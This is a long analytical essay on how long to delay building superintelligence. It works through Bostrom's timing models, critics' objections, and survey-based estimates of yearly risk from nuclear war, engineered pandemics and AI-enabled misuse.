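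In the base case, if a pause has no other downsides and a future without superintelligence is worthless, a one-year pause is worthwhile when its chance of becoming permanent is below 2.4 percent. For a ten-year pause the limit is 14 percent, because ten years of research cut the transition risk from 20 to 7 percent. Both limits rise if a future without superintelligence has value. If it were half as good as the future after a successful launch, the one-year limit would be 6 percent.

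There is little evidence about how likely a pause is to last for decades once it has begun. Greenblatt has guessed that the world has about a 3 percent chance of coordinating a pause of more than three decades before very dangerous AI arrives. That figure includes futures in which nobody pauses, so the chance that a pause lasts that long once it has begun could be much higher.

### One price with three meanings

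A "1 percent risk" from a year of delay could mean three things. It could be a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in every year of waiting. It could be a single 1 percent chance, taken when the pause begins, that the pause never ends. Or it could mean that 1 percent of the people now alive die each year before the benefits arrive. The table gives the chance of a successful launch in the base case on the impersonal standard, assuming delay does no other harm.

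| What the 1 percent means | Launch after 1 year | After 8 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 81.2% | 84.4% | 73% |
| One-off chance that the pause never ends | 81.2% | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| Yearly deaths before the benefits arrive | 82.0% | 91.4% | 99.2% |

If waiting carries a yearly chance of catastrophe, people should launch after about eight years. If it instead carries a one-off chance that the pause becomes permanent, the first year looks the same, but once the pause has begun there is no reason to end it while research is still lowering the transition risk. Deaths among people now alive don't change the chance of a successful launch, so an impersonal planner would wait for more than a century. But for a person alive today who faces a constant 1 percent yearly risk of dying, the first row gives the chance of living to see a successful launch, which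 peaks at about eight years.

The advisers should also want different things done during the wait. Arms control and defences against pandemics would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe and make a longer pause acceptable. A fixed expiry date, or an agreement to end the pause once developers pass safety tests, would make the pause less likely to become permanent. Better medicine would reduce deaths before launch, perhaps with the help of narrow AI systems that a pause on superintelligence could still allow.

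## How long should the wait be if only people alive today count?

On the person-affecting standard, deaths during the wait for a safer launch count heavily against delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models how heavily they count. In his simpler models, people can launch whenever they like, and research lowers the transition risk at a steady rate. Later models let the speed of research, the death rate and the evidence about safety change over time.

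Bostrom contrasts his approach with a comparison that Hunt and Yampolskiy made in 2023, when they called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette. A person can avoid the danger of Russian roulette by refusing to play. Bostrom thinks people today are more like heart patients, who still have heart disease if they refuse surgery, because most people alive now will die within a few decades if nothing changes. His first model uses one line of arithmetic to calculate how much risk they should accept from building superintelligence.

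### Forty years against 1,400

Suppose the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom estimates that without it, the average person would live another 40 years. He subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from the worldwide life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounds the result to 40.

He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate the same as that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of such people die each year. At a constant 0.07 percent, the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

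If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after deciding to launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6 percent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would drop to 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on a near-complete cure for ageing. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections, and because the estimate leaves out more radical possibilities such as copying minds into computers.

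Bostrom suggests that, on these assumptions, the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100 percent, because a misaligned AI might leave some people alive.

### Deriving the best delay

Most people who want a delay do not want to wait forever, so the comparison with never launching is of limited use. In Appendix A of the paper, Bostrom adds the option of launching later. Before the launch, people die at a constant yearly rate m0 = 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch, the rate is m1 = 1/1,400. The transition risk q(T) falls exponentially at the rate r, as it does in the base case. If the launch comes after T years, the life expectancy of a person alive today is

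E(T) = (1 − exp(−m0T))/m0 + exp(−m0T) × (1 − q(T))/m1.

The first term is the average number of years the person lives before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Differentiating E(T) and dividing out the common factors shows that waiting helps while

m1 + r × q > m0 × (1 − q).

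Multiplying each side by 1,400 converts it into years of life. At today's 20 percent risk, waiting brings gains at a rate of 30.5 life-years per year: one year of ordinary life, and 29.5 from the falling transition risk. The chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded costs 28. Waiting is worthwhile at first, but only just, and the gain shrinks as the risk falls. The two sides are equal at the launch threshold

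q* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

As in Binder's model, the best delay is the time the transition risk takes to fall to this threshold. In the base case, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6 percent, and the risk falls from 20 percent to that level in about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent instead, the wait is a little over nine years. The eight-month delay raises life expectancy only slightly, from 1,120 years to just under 1,121.

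If research makes no progress, r is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − m1/m0, or 97.1 percent, the same as in the launch-or-never comparison. Launching at once is then better than waiting even at a 95 percent risk, a result Haggstrom cites as an example of what the analysis implies.

The next table gives the best delay for other combinations.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
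|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom prints 14.3 years for the top right cell, but this is a slip, because his own formula gives 31.4.

### Why ageing shortens the wait

With the same transition risk and rate of research, the impersonal model gives a wait of 29 years at an interim hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The person-affecting model gives eight months because it includes ordinary ageing. Its yearly chance of death is 2.5 percent, 25 times the hazard in the impersonal model, and most of those deaths are from age-related disease.

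War and misuse make much less difference. Adding a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe to Bostrom's death rate shortens the wait from eight months to about four. But if medicine had already ended ageing and the death rate were 0.07 percent a year, his formula with the same added risk would give a wait of 29 years, as the impersonal model does.

The best launch date by one standard does badly by the other. On Bostrom's assumptions, about half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year wait, and life expectancy today would be about 690 years instead of 1,121. Launching after eight months would leave a total risk of almost 19 percent on the impersonal standard, compared with under 4 percent after a 29-year wait.

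However, the death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for the near future. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. At a constant 2.5 percent, 22 percent of them would die in the first ten years. The current death rate is about 0.75 percent a year, which makes the threshold in the base case 6 percent and the best delay about eleven years.

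On these assumptions, the best wait is probably a little shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The best launch date depends on their death rate at launch. If that rate had reached 1 percent a year, the wait would be between eight and nine years. Replacing the constant death rate with a realistic one therefore lengthens the wait from months to most of a decade. In the base case, this matters more than any refinement Bostrom adds to his single-phase model.

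### Discounting and quality of life

The calculations so far count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, but many people care less about later years simply because they are later. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate, ρ, on top of the chance of dying before those years arrive. At his middle rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years expected without a launch are worth about 18. Because discounting reduces the first figure far more than the second, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never comparison drops from 97 to about 44 percent.

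Discounting lengthens the best delay for the same reason. In the base case, a 3 percent discount rate raises it from eight months to 2.6 years. The effect is largest when the transition risk is high and research is slow. If that risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Better living conditions after the launch pull the other way. Bostrom gives each year of life a weight for its quality, which turns life-years into quality-adjusted life-years. Let v be the value of a person's remaining life without superintelligence, as a fraction of its value after a successful launch. His threshold can then be written

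q* = (1 − v) × (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r).

If life after the launch is better, v is smaller, the threshold is higher and people should launch sooner. But v can't fall below zero, so once it is close to zero, further improvements hardly move the threshold, and all that matters is the chance of living to see a successful launch. With a 50 percent risk today, base-case progress and a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait is 11.3 years if the quality of life stays the same, 6.7 years if it doubles and 4.1 years if it rises tenfold. Even with unlimited improvement, the best wait would be about 3.6 years.

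The formula also shows why a higher discount rate can either lengthen or shorten the best delay. A higher rate makes a long life after the launch less valuable, which raises v and favours waiting. It also makes people more impatient for the better life to begin, which raises the fraction on the right and favours an early launch. The table gives the best delay under base-case progress.

| Discount rate | Same quality, 20% risk | Same quality, 50% risk | Double quality, 20% risk | Double quality, 50% risk |
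|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 6 months | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | none | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | none | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | none | 5.7 years |

A higher discount rate always means a longer wait if superintelligence only lengthens life, but it can mean a shorter wait if superintelligence also doubles the quality of life. Bostrom attributes this reversal to the size of the quality gap, but his appendix shows that the speed of research matters too. When the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 22 to 31 years, even with double quality. With research that slow, the fraction on the right is already close to 1 and can't rise much.

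### Diminishing value of extra years

The models so far treat 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom doubts that people value their lives this way. He observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus for accepting.

He therefore replaces the total x of discounted, quality-adjusted years with

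u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where a higher γ means that extra years lose their value faster. Studies in health economics of how people value length of life suggest a γ between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26. The adjustment lengthens the wait. With double quality and a 3 percent discount rate, the base case changes from an immediate launch to a delay of 1.1 years, and the wait at a 50 percent risk grows from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Across the whole range of γ, the base-case delay runs from about two months to just under two years.

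The adjustment is mild compared with the intuition behind it. A person with a γ of 0.26 would refuse a gamble between doubling their remaining years and dying at 50 percent odds, but accept it at a 60 percent chance of doubling. Many people who refuse the first gamble would surely refuse the second as well. For them, even Bostrom's most cautious single-phase estimates of the wait are probably too short.

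### Who should want an early launch?

Individuals differ widely from the average. With base-case progress, someone who can expect ten more years of life should accept a launch at any transition risk below about 48 percent. For someone with 70 years left, the threshold is 11 percent and the best wait is more than five years. Some young people could wait even longer. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after the launch. As long as that lasts, they lose nothing by waiting in the undiscounted model, and research keeps making the launch safer.

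People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Prioritarian ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and Bostrom concludes that these theories favour an earlier launch than his main models do. People in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth is not a reason to wait longer.

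The strongest argument for a considerably longer wait is that about seventy years make a full life, so the old have already had their share and the young have the most to lose. Bostrom thinks this idea appeals to people because old age today brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that they valued their time highly, but not how they would value a thousand more years.

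Concern for relatives does little to determine how long to wait, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers.

The benefits might also reach only some people. If half the population got lives of 1,400 years and the rest got nothing, the base-case wait would grow only from eight months to eleven, because the average gain would still be very large. But the people left out would face a risk of about 18 percent for no benefit.

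### The 3 percent deal

One critic restated the launch-or-never comparison as a deal in which superintelligence would kill 97 percent of the population, picked at random, and the other 3 percent would live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so by Bostrom's arithmetic the deal is worth taking. Bostrom allows this reading in a footnote, where he notes that the transition risk can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills.

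Most people would find the deal horrible. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97 percent chance that everybody dies, because the deal leaves survivors who could have descendants. The critic concluded that the original gamble must be even worse than the deal.

Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The comparison shows only when a launch raises life expectancy. It ignores fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, which his later models and discussion address. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery also leaves some people with much more life than others, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

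These replies weaken the comparison between the two cases but do not remove the problem. The critic pointed out that launches in the more careful models also carry substantial risks, so anyone can construct a similar deal for them. In the base case, that deal would kill 18.6 percent of people for certain. The argument about descendants depends on whether future generations count, which Bostrom's analysis leaves out, and not on how bad the lottery is.

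### Would the launch ever come?

The same critic suspected that following the model would mean postponing superintelligence forever. Suppose the optimal wait is three years. A year later there is a new population, also with an average of 40 years left, so the same calculation gives another three-year wait.

This would be right if the transition risk stayed the same, but in the model the risk falls every year and the threshold does not change. After one year, the remaining wait is two years, no matter who is alive then. Even if the decision-makers were always young people with a death rate of 0.1 percent a year, they would launch after about 41 years in the base case. The delay would be endless only if research stalled while the risk was still above the threshold, or if the decision-makers were always as safe as people would be after the launch.

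Bostrom sees a danger that people will delay the launch indefinitely. A society might postpone each launch date as it arrives, much as a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may keep putting it off at the edge, because people give an unpleasant moment much more weight when it is close. A group that always favours waiting decades could cause a similar delay, since new people with their own reasons to wait may have replaced its members by the planned date. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but worries about it more if a single actor or international body controls the date.

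### Life extension without superintelligence

A treatment for ageing would justify a longer wait if ageing is the main reason to hurry. Halving Bostrom's death rate to 1.25 percent a year lowers the base-case threshold to 10 percent and lengthens the wait from eight months to six and a half years. Cutting the death rate to a tenth instead gives a wait of about 24 years.

Bostrom agrees with the principle. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch in fifty years instead. The treatment would not have to exist yet, as long as people could count on living to receive it. Critics objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the speed of safety research in detail.

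In the comments on his paper, Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far, and that effective treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world quickly. AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research. He also discussed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He thinks there is a fair chance that present methods preserve people well enough for revival, but hardly anyone signs up, and those who do face a long separation from everyone they know.

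He acknowledged that he gave no probabilities. Without them, the short waits in his main tables apply only if medicine makes no great advance before the launch. That assumption is reasonable for a delay of months but much weaker for a delay of decades.

### What do people alive today care about?

The commenter habryka complained that the paper's most important assumption is too easy to miss. In habryka's view, a large gamble on AI follows almost automatically once a model ignores future generations and allows no other route to a very long life. Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality.

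In reply, Bostrom pointed to his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and asked whether the assumption could be "more up front than in the title". He said he does not endorse the person-affecting standard as the whole of ethics. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies on its own, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal standard.

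The title does not fully answer the complaint, because existing people care about more than their own lives. Habryka suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most would call it a catastrophe, though little would be lost by the standard of Bostrom's models. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally, and that they spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or climate change. This is a fair description of budgets, but it shows only that people give future generations less weight than themselves, not that they give them none.

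Giving a little weight to humanity's survival is enough to change how long the wait should be. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, then in the base case they could wait almost eleven years instead of eight months, which would cut the transition risk at launch from 18.6 to about 6 percent.

Others objected that the analysis bypasses people's own judgement. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, argued that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a social planner schedule the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. This defends the calculation as advice, but doesn't address who should decide when one operation affects billions of people who disagree about having it. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent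 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration and drop its qualifications, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. In his foreword, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers or the formal apparatus. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, and concludes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

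## How large is the yearly risk from misuse and conflict?

War and engineered disease count against delay on both the person-affecting and impersonal standards of value, but in different amounts. To weigh them, we need the yearly chance of death they add for each person now alive on the first standard, and their yearly chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects on the second. Few published estimates give either number. Most give the chance of a catastrophe above a certain size, such as ten million deaths, over years or decades.

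The period is easy to convert. If an event has probability p over T years, the constant yearly rate that would produce it is

d = −ln(1 − p)/T.

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century works out to 0.034 percent a year. Converting an estimate for one size of catastrophe into an estimate for another is much harder than converting a century's risk into a yearly one, and a mistake there can change the hazard a thousandfold.

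### Where the estimates come from

Ord's figures are one author's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from many people in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and published the results in 2023. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Those totals include extinction by AI, much of which belongs in the transition risk, so a timing model needs the separate answers on war and disease.

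According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, XPT participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They also estimated the chance of extinction, which included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The expert median for the first question comes from only 12 specialists.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the project's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median answer was 5 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters, while a sample of the American public said 10 percent.

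Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated how likely various causes were to kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Some started from history, such as two world wars in a century. Others multiplied the chance of a war over Taiwan by the chance that it would kill that many people. Their combined estimate for a world war was 12 percent, although one forecaster estimated 40 percent. The estimates for different causes shouldn't be added together because the categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

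For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

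*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly risk of bioterrorism by individuals and very small groups, not states. It starts with the number of people who have relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus without being stopped, how many of those would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. The central estimate is 0.15 percent a year without advanced AI help and 1.0 percent with it, but the plausible range with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. The median estimate from eleven reviewers was 0.6 percent with AI help.

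Two newer surveys concern AI more broadly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds and showed them one another's answers and reasons. On average, the experts saw a 21 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about AI-related catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid.

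The lowest estimate comes from Vasco Grilo's EA Forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, which puts the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion.

| Event | Severity | Period | Source and method | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Ord, personal judgement | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Ord, personal judgement | 0.034% |
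| Nuclear war | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2022 to 2100 | 2022 tournament, medians | 0.11% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| Nuclear war | Extinction, or under 5,000 survivors | 2022 to 2100 | 2022 tournament, medians | 0.007% (experts), 0.001% (superforecasters) |
| Engineered pathogen | Extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 2022 tournament, medians | 0.013% (experts), 0.0001% (superforecasters) |
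| Nuclear war | At least 10 million deaths | 2024 to 2045 | Williams and colleagues, survey medians | 0.25% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| World war | Over 1 million deaths in one year | 10 years | Samotsvety, pooled forecasts | 1.3% |
| Biological weapons | Over 1 million deaths in one year | 10 years | Samotsvety, pooled forecasts | 0.2% |
| Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | Forecasting Research Institute, expert median | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
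| Epidemic started by a lone attacker | About 2.5 million deaths | One year | Righetti, step-by-step model | 0.15%, or 1.0% with AI help |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 5 years | Saeri and colleagues, panel average | 4.7% |
| AI-related catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2026 to 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, expert median | 0.03% (slow AI progress), 0.14% (rapid) |
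| Nuclear war | Extinction | One year | Grilo, calculation | 0.0000000006% |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in the severity of the events they cover. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The same panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress.

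But severity doesn't fully explain why the estimates differ. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, at about 0.05 percent a year. Two years later, a different group of superforecasters gave the same rate for a war with ten million deaths. Both can be right only if nearly every nuclear war that kills ten million people goes on to kill hundreds of millions. More likely, forecasts of such small probabilities can be several times too high or too low.

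Experts and superforecasters also disagree with each other, most of all about disease. In the tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.01 percent. People who already worry about a danger may be more likely to become experts in it, which could raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which does little to prepare them to judge events that have never happened.

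Past events do not settle who is right. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that countries have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict in eighty years, and that this case may have little relevance today. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median forecast was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave an 80 percent chance of no attack.

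### The estimate of 6 in a trillion

Grilo's figure is more than a million times lower than Ord's for nuclear war. The calculation begins by multiplying three numbers:

- a 1.31 percent yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from a forecast of 29 percent by 2050 on the website Metaculus;
- a 4.22 percent chance that the world would then produce too little food, from a simulation of how many weapons would explode, how many would hit cities and industry, and how much sunlight the soot would block;
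- a one-in-a-million chance that humanity would die out in such a famine, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

The product is about 5.5 × 10^−10. Grilo also fitted statistical models to the death tolls of past wars, which gave a yearly extinction risk of 6.4 × 10^−14. The final figure is the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product).

The third input is the weakest. A commenter objected that a million years is how long a mammal species lasts on average, not how long it lasts in a famine. Using that average would put the chance of extinction at one in a million with or without a nuclear war, so the war would add no risk. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals and would face a similar risk only if food ran short. This explains why a famine would raise the risk, but it gives no particular reason to put it at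 one in a million.

The record of past wars leaves even more room for disagreement. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo discusses another writer's analysis, which fits a power law to past wars and gives any given war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. Under a power law, the chance of a larger war falls fairly slowly with its size, but Grilo thinks the real chance falls much faster among the largest wars. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the results vary greatly with the method of fitting the curve. One power-law estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 0.01 percent, over a billion times Grilo's own estimate from war data. All of these curves extend far beyond the deadliest war on record. A critic in *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?* doubts that history alone could justify a yearly risk below one in a billion, since our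 species is less than about a million years old.

Taking the geometric mean lowers the estimate further. If Grilo's two results were equally likely to be right, the overall risk would be their ordinary average, which is nearly fifty times higher than 6 in a trillion. A commenter on the original post similarly argued that anyone who sees a 10 percent chance that the true risk is above 0.001 percent a year must put the overall risk at 0.0001 percent or more, however small it is in the other 90 percent of cases. Grilo accepted the principle but still expected the risk to be astronomically low. He replied that his model would have to miss 99.9998 percent of the danger for the superforecasters to be right.

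The commenter did not find that surprising. When a model gives a number that small, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Before 2008, standard models made mass defaults on mortgage-backed securities look almost impossible. This is a good reason not to use 6 in a trillion as a hazard rate, but it does not show that Ord is right. One of Grilo's critics also thinks that Ord's nuclear estimate is too high for direct extinction. A reply in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the direct risk well below 0.1 percent by 2100.

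### From catastrophes to deaths and extinction

The most common error with these figures is to treat the chance of a catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) shows how easily this happens. It turns the answers given to Saeri and colleagues into one-in-five odds that AI will become dangerously good at weapons or do harm that "could kill millions", but a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also have counted as a catastrophe in their survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

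Treating the yearly chance of an epidemic as the yearly chance of extinction greatly shortens the delay calculated in a timing model. With the 1.5 percent yearly chance of an epidemic as the interim hazard, the base-case delay is four and a half years on the impersonal standard. If one such epidemic in a thousand led to extinction, the correct hazard would be 0.0015 percent and the delay about 69 years.

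On the person-affecting standard, the yearly risk from an event is its yearly chance multiplied by the share of people it would kill. A 1.5 percent yearly chance of 100,000 deaths means 1,500 expected deaths a year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that adds about 2 in 10 million to each person's yearly risk of death. The next table shows the same calculation for larger events.

| Event | Yearly chance | Deaths | Added yearly risk of death per person |
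|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, with capable AI | 1.5% | 100,000 | 0.00002% |
| Nuclear war | 0.25% | 10 million | 0.0003% |
| World war as deadly as the Second World War | 1.3% | 80 million | 0.013% |
| Nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 820 million | 0.011% |
| Engineered pandemic, if Ord's existential catastrophe kills everyone | 0.034% | 8.2 billion | 0.034% |

The first, second and fourth rows use the smallest death toll that would count, so the true figures are higher. Righetti's model allows for larger epidemics and gives 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI help, or about 0.0002 percent of humanity. All of these figures are far below ordinary mortality, which is about 0.75 percent a year. To double the 2.5 percent yearly death rate that Bostrom assumes, misuse and conflict would have to add a 2.5 percent yearly chance that everyone dies, or a 25 percent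 yearly chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Doubling the actual rate would require a 7.5 percent yearly chance of losing a tenth, and every estimate above is far lower.

The impersonal standard requires a different multiplier, the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction or some other permanent loss. The tournament's forecasts give a rough estimate of this chance for nuclear war. Experts put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8 percent and of nuclear extinction at 0.55 percent, while superforecasters said 4 percent and 0.074 percent. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that such a catastrophe would have about a 7 percent chance of ending in extinction according to the experts, and about 2 percent according to the superforecasters. These are ratios of medians, and few participants are likely to have checked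 that their two answers were consistent.

### Lasting damage from smaller catastrophes

Survivors of a war might never rebuild, or they might rebuild under worse governments and handle the arrival of superintelligence badly. On the impersonal standard, the interim hazard should include each such war, weighted by the share of the future's expected value it would destroy. If a world war has a 1.3 percent yearly chance and would destroy a tenth of that value on average, it contributes 0.13 percent a year. That is more than a hundred times Ord's figure for nuclear war and nearly four times his figure for engineered pandemics.

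Greenblatt's estimate of the loss from a year of delay uses the same reasoning, which starts from a 1 percent yearly chance of an outside shock. Samotsvety's forecast for a world war supports that figure. No data support the assumption that a shock would eliminate a tenth of the future's value, and the estimated hazard changes in proportion to that fraction.

The case for a large loss depends on how a war would affect the later development of AI. One of Grilo's critics argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war that wrecked NATO and Russia could leave a dictatorship with the most powerful AI and the ability to impose its values permanently. States might also release secret stocks of biological weapons during the fighting, after defences against disease had broken down. McAleese notes that societies suffering badly from climate change could become desperate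 enough to try risky technologies.

Grilo expects the survivors of a nuclear war to recover fully, and would not be surprised if the chance of a war leading to permanent AI-backed tyranny were below 1 in 100 million this century. He also thinks people tend to move to vaguer dangers once research has shown the measurable ones to be small. That is a fair criticism of some arguments, but political effects are hard to measure whatever their size. A war could also lower the risk from AI, since destroying chip factories would delay superintelligence and perhaps give safety researchers more time, if they could still do their work.

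### Does AI raise or lower the hazard?

The yearly risk while waiting would vary even without AI, so a constant rate is at best an average over many possible political futures. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and gave such an invasion a 25 percent chance by 2030. Six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

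AI could raise the yearly risk by giving more people dangerous skills. The 1.5 percent forecast was conditional on AI matching top virologists on the troubleshooting test, and the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had done so. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The yearly risk has not necessarily risen fivefold, because people who expected the result in the 2030s may have pictured AI systems that were also much better at everything else an attacker would need.

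In experiments, language models have helped novices answer biology questions on a computer but have not raised the share who complete core laboratory tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and half had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

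That result is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models, because so few people finished that the trial could not rule out AI raising the completion rate by about eleven percentage points. Righetti's increase from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year assumes a gain of ten points among science graduates, plus AI help in planning an attack. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

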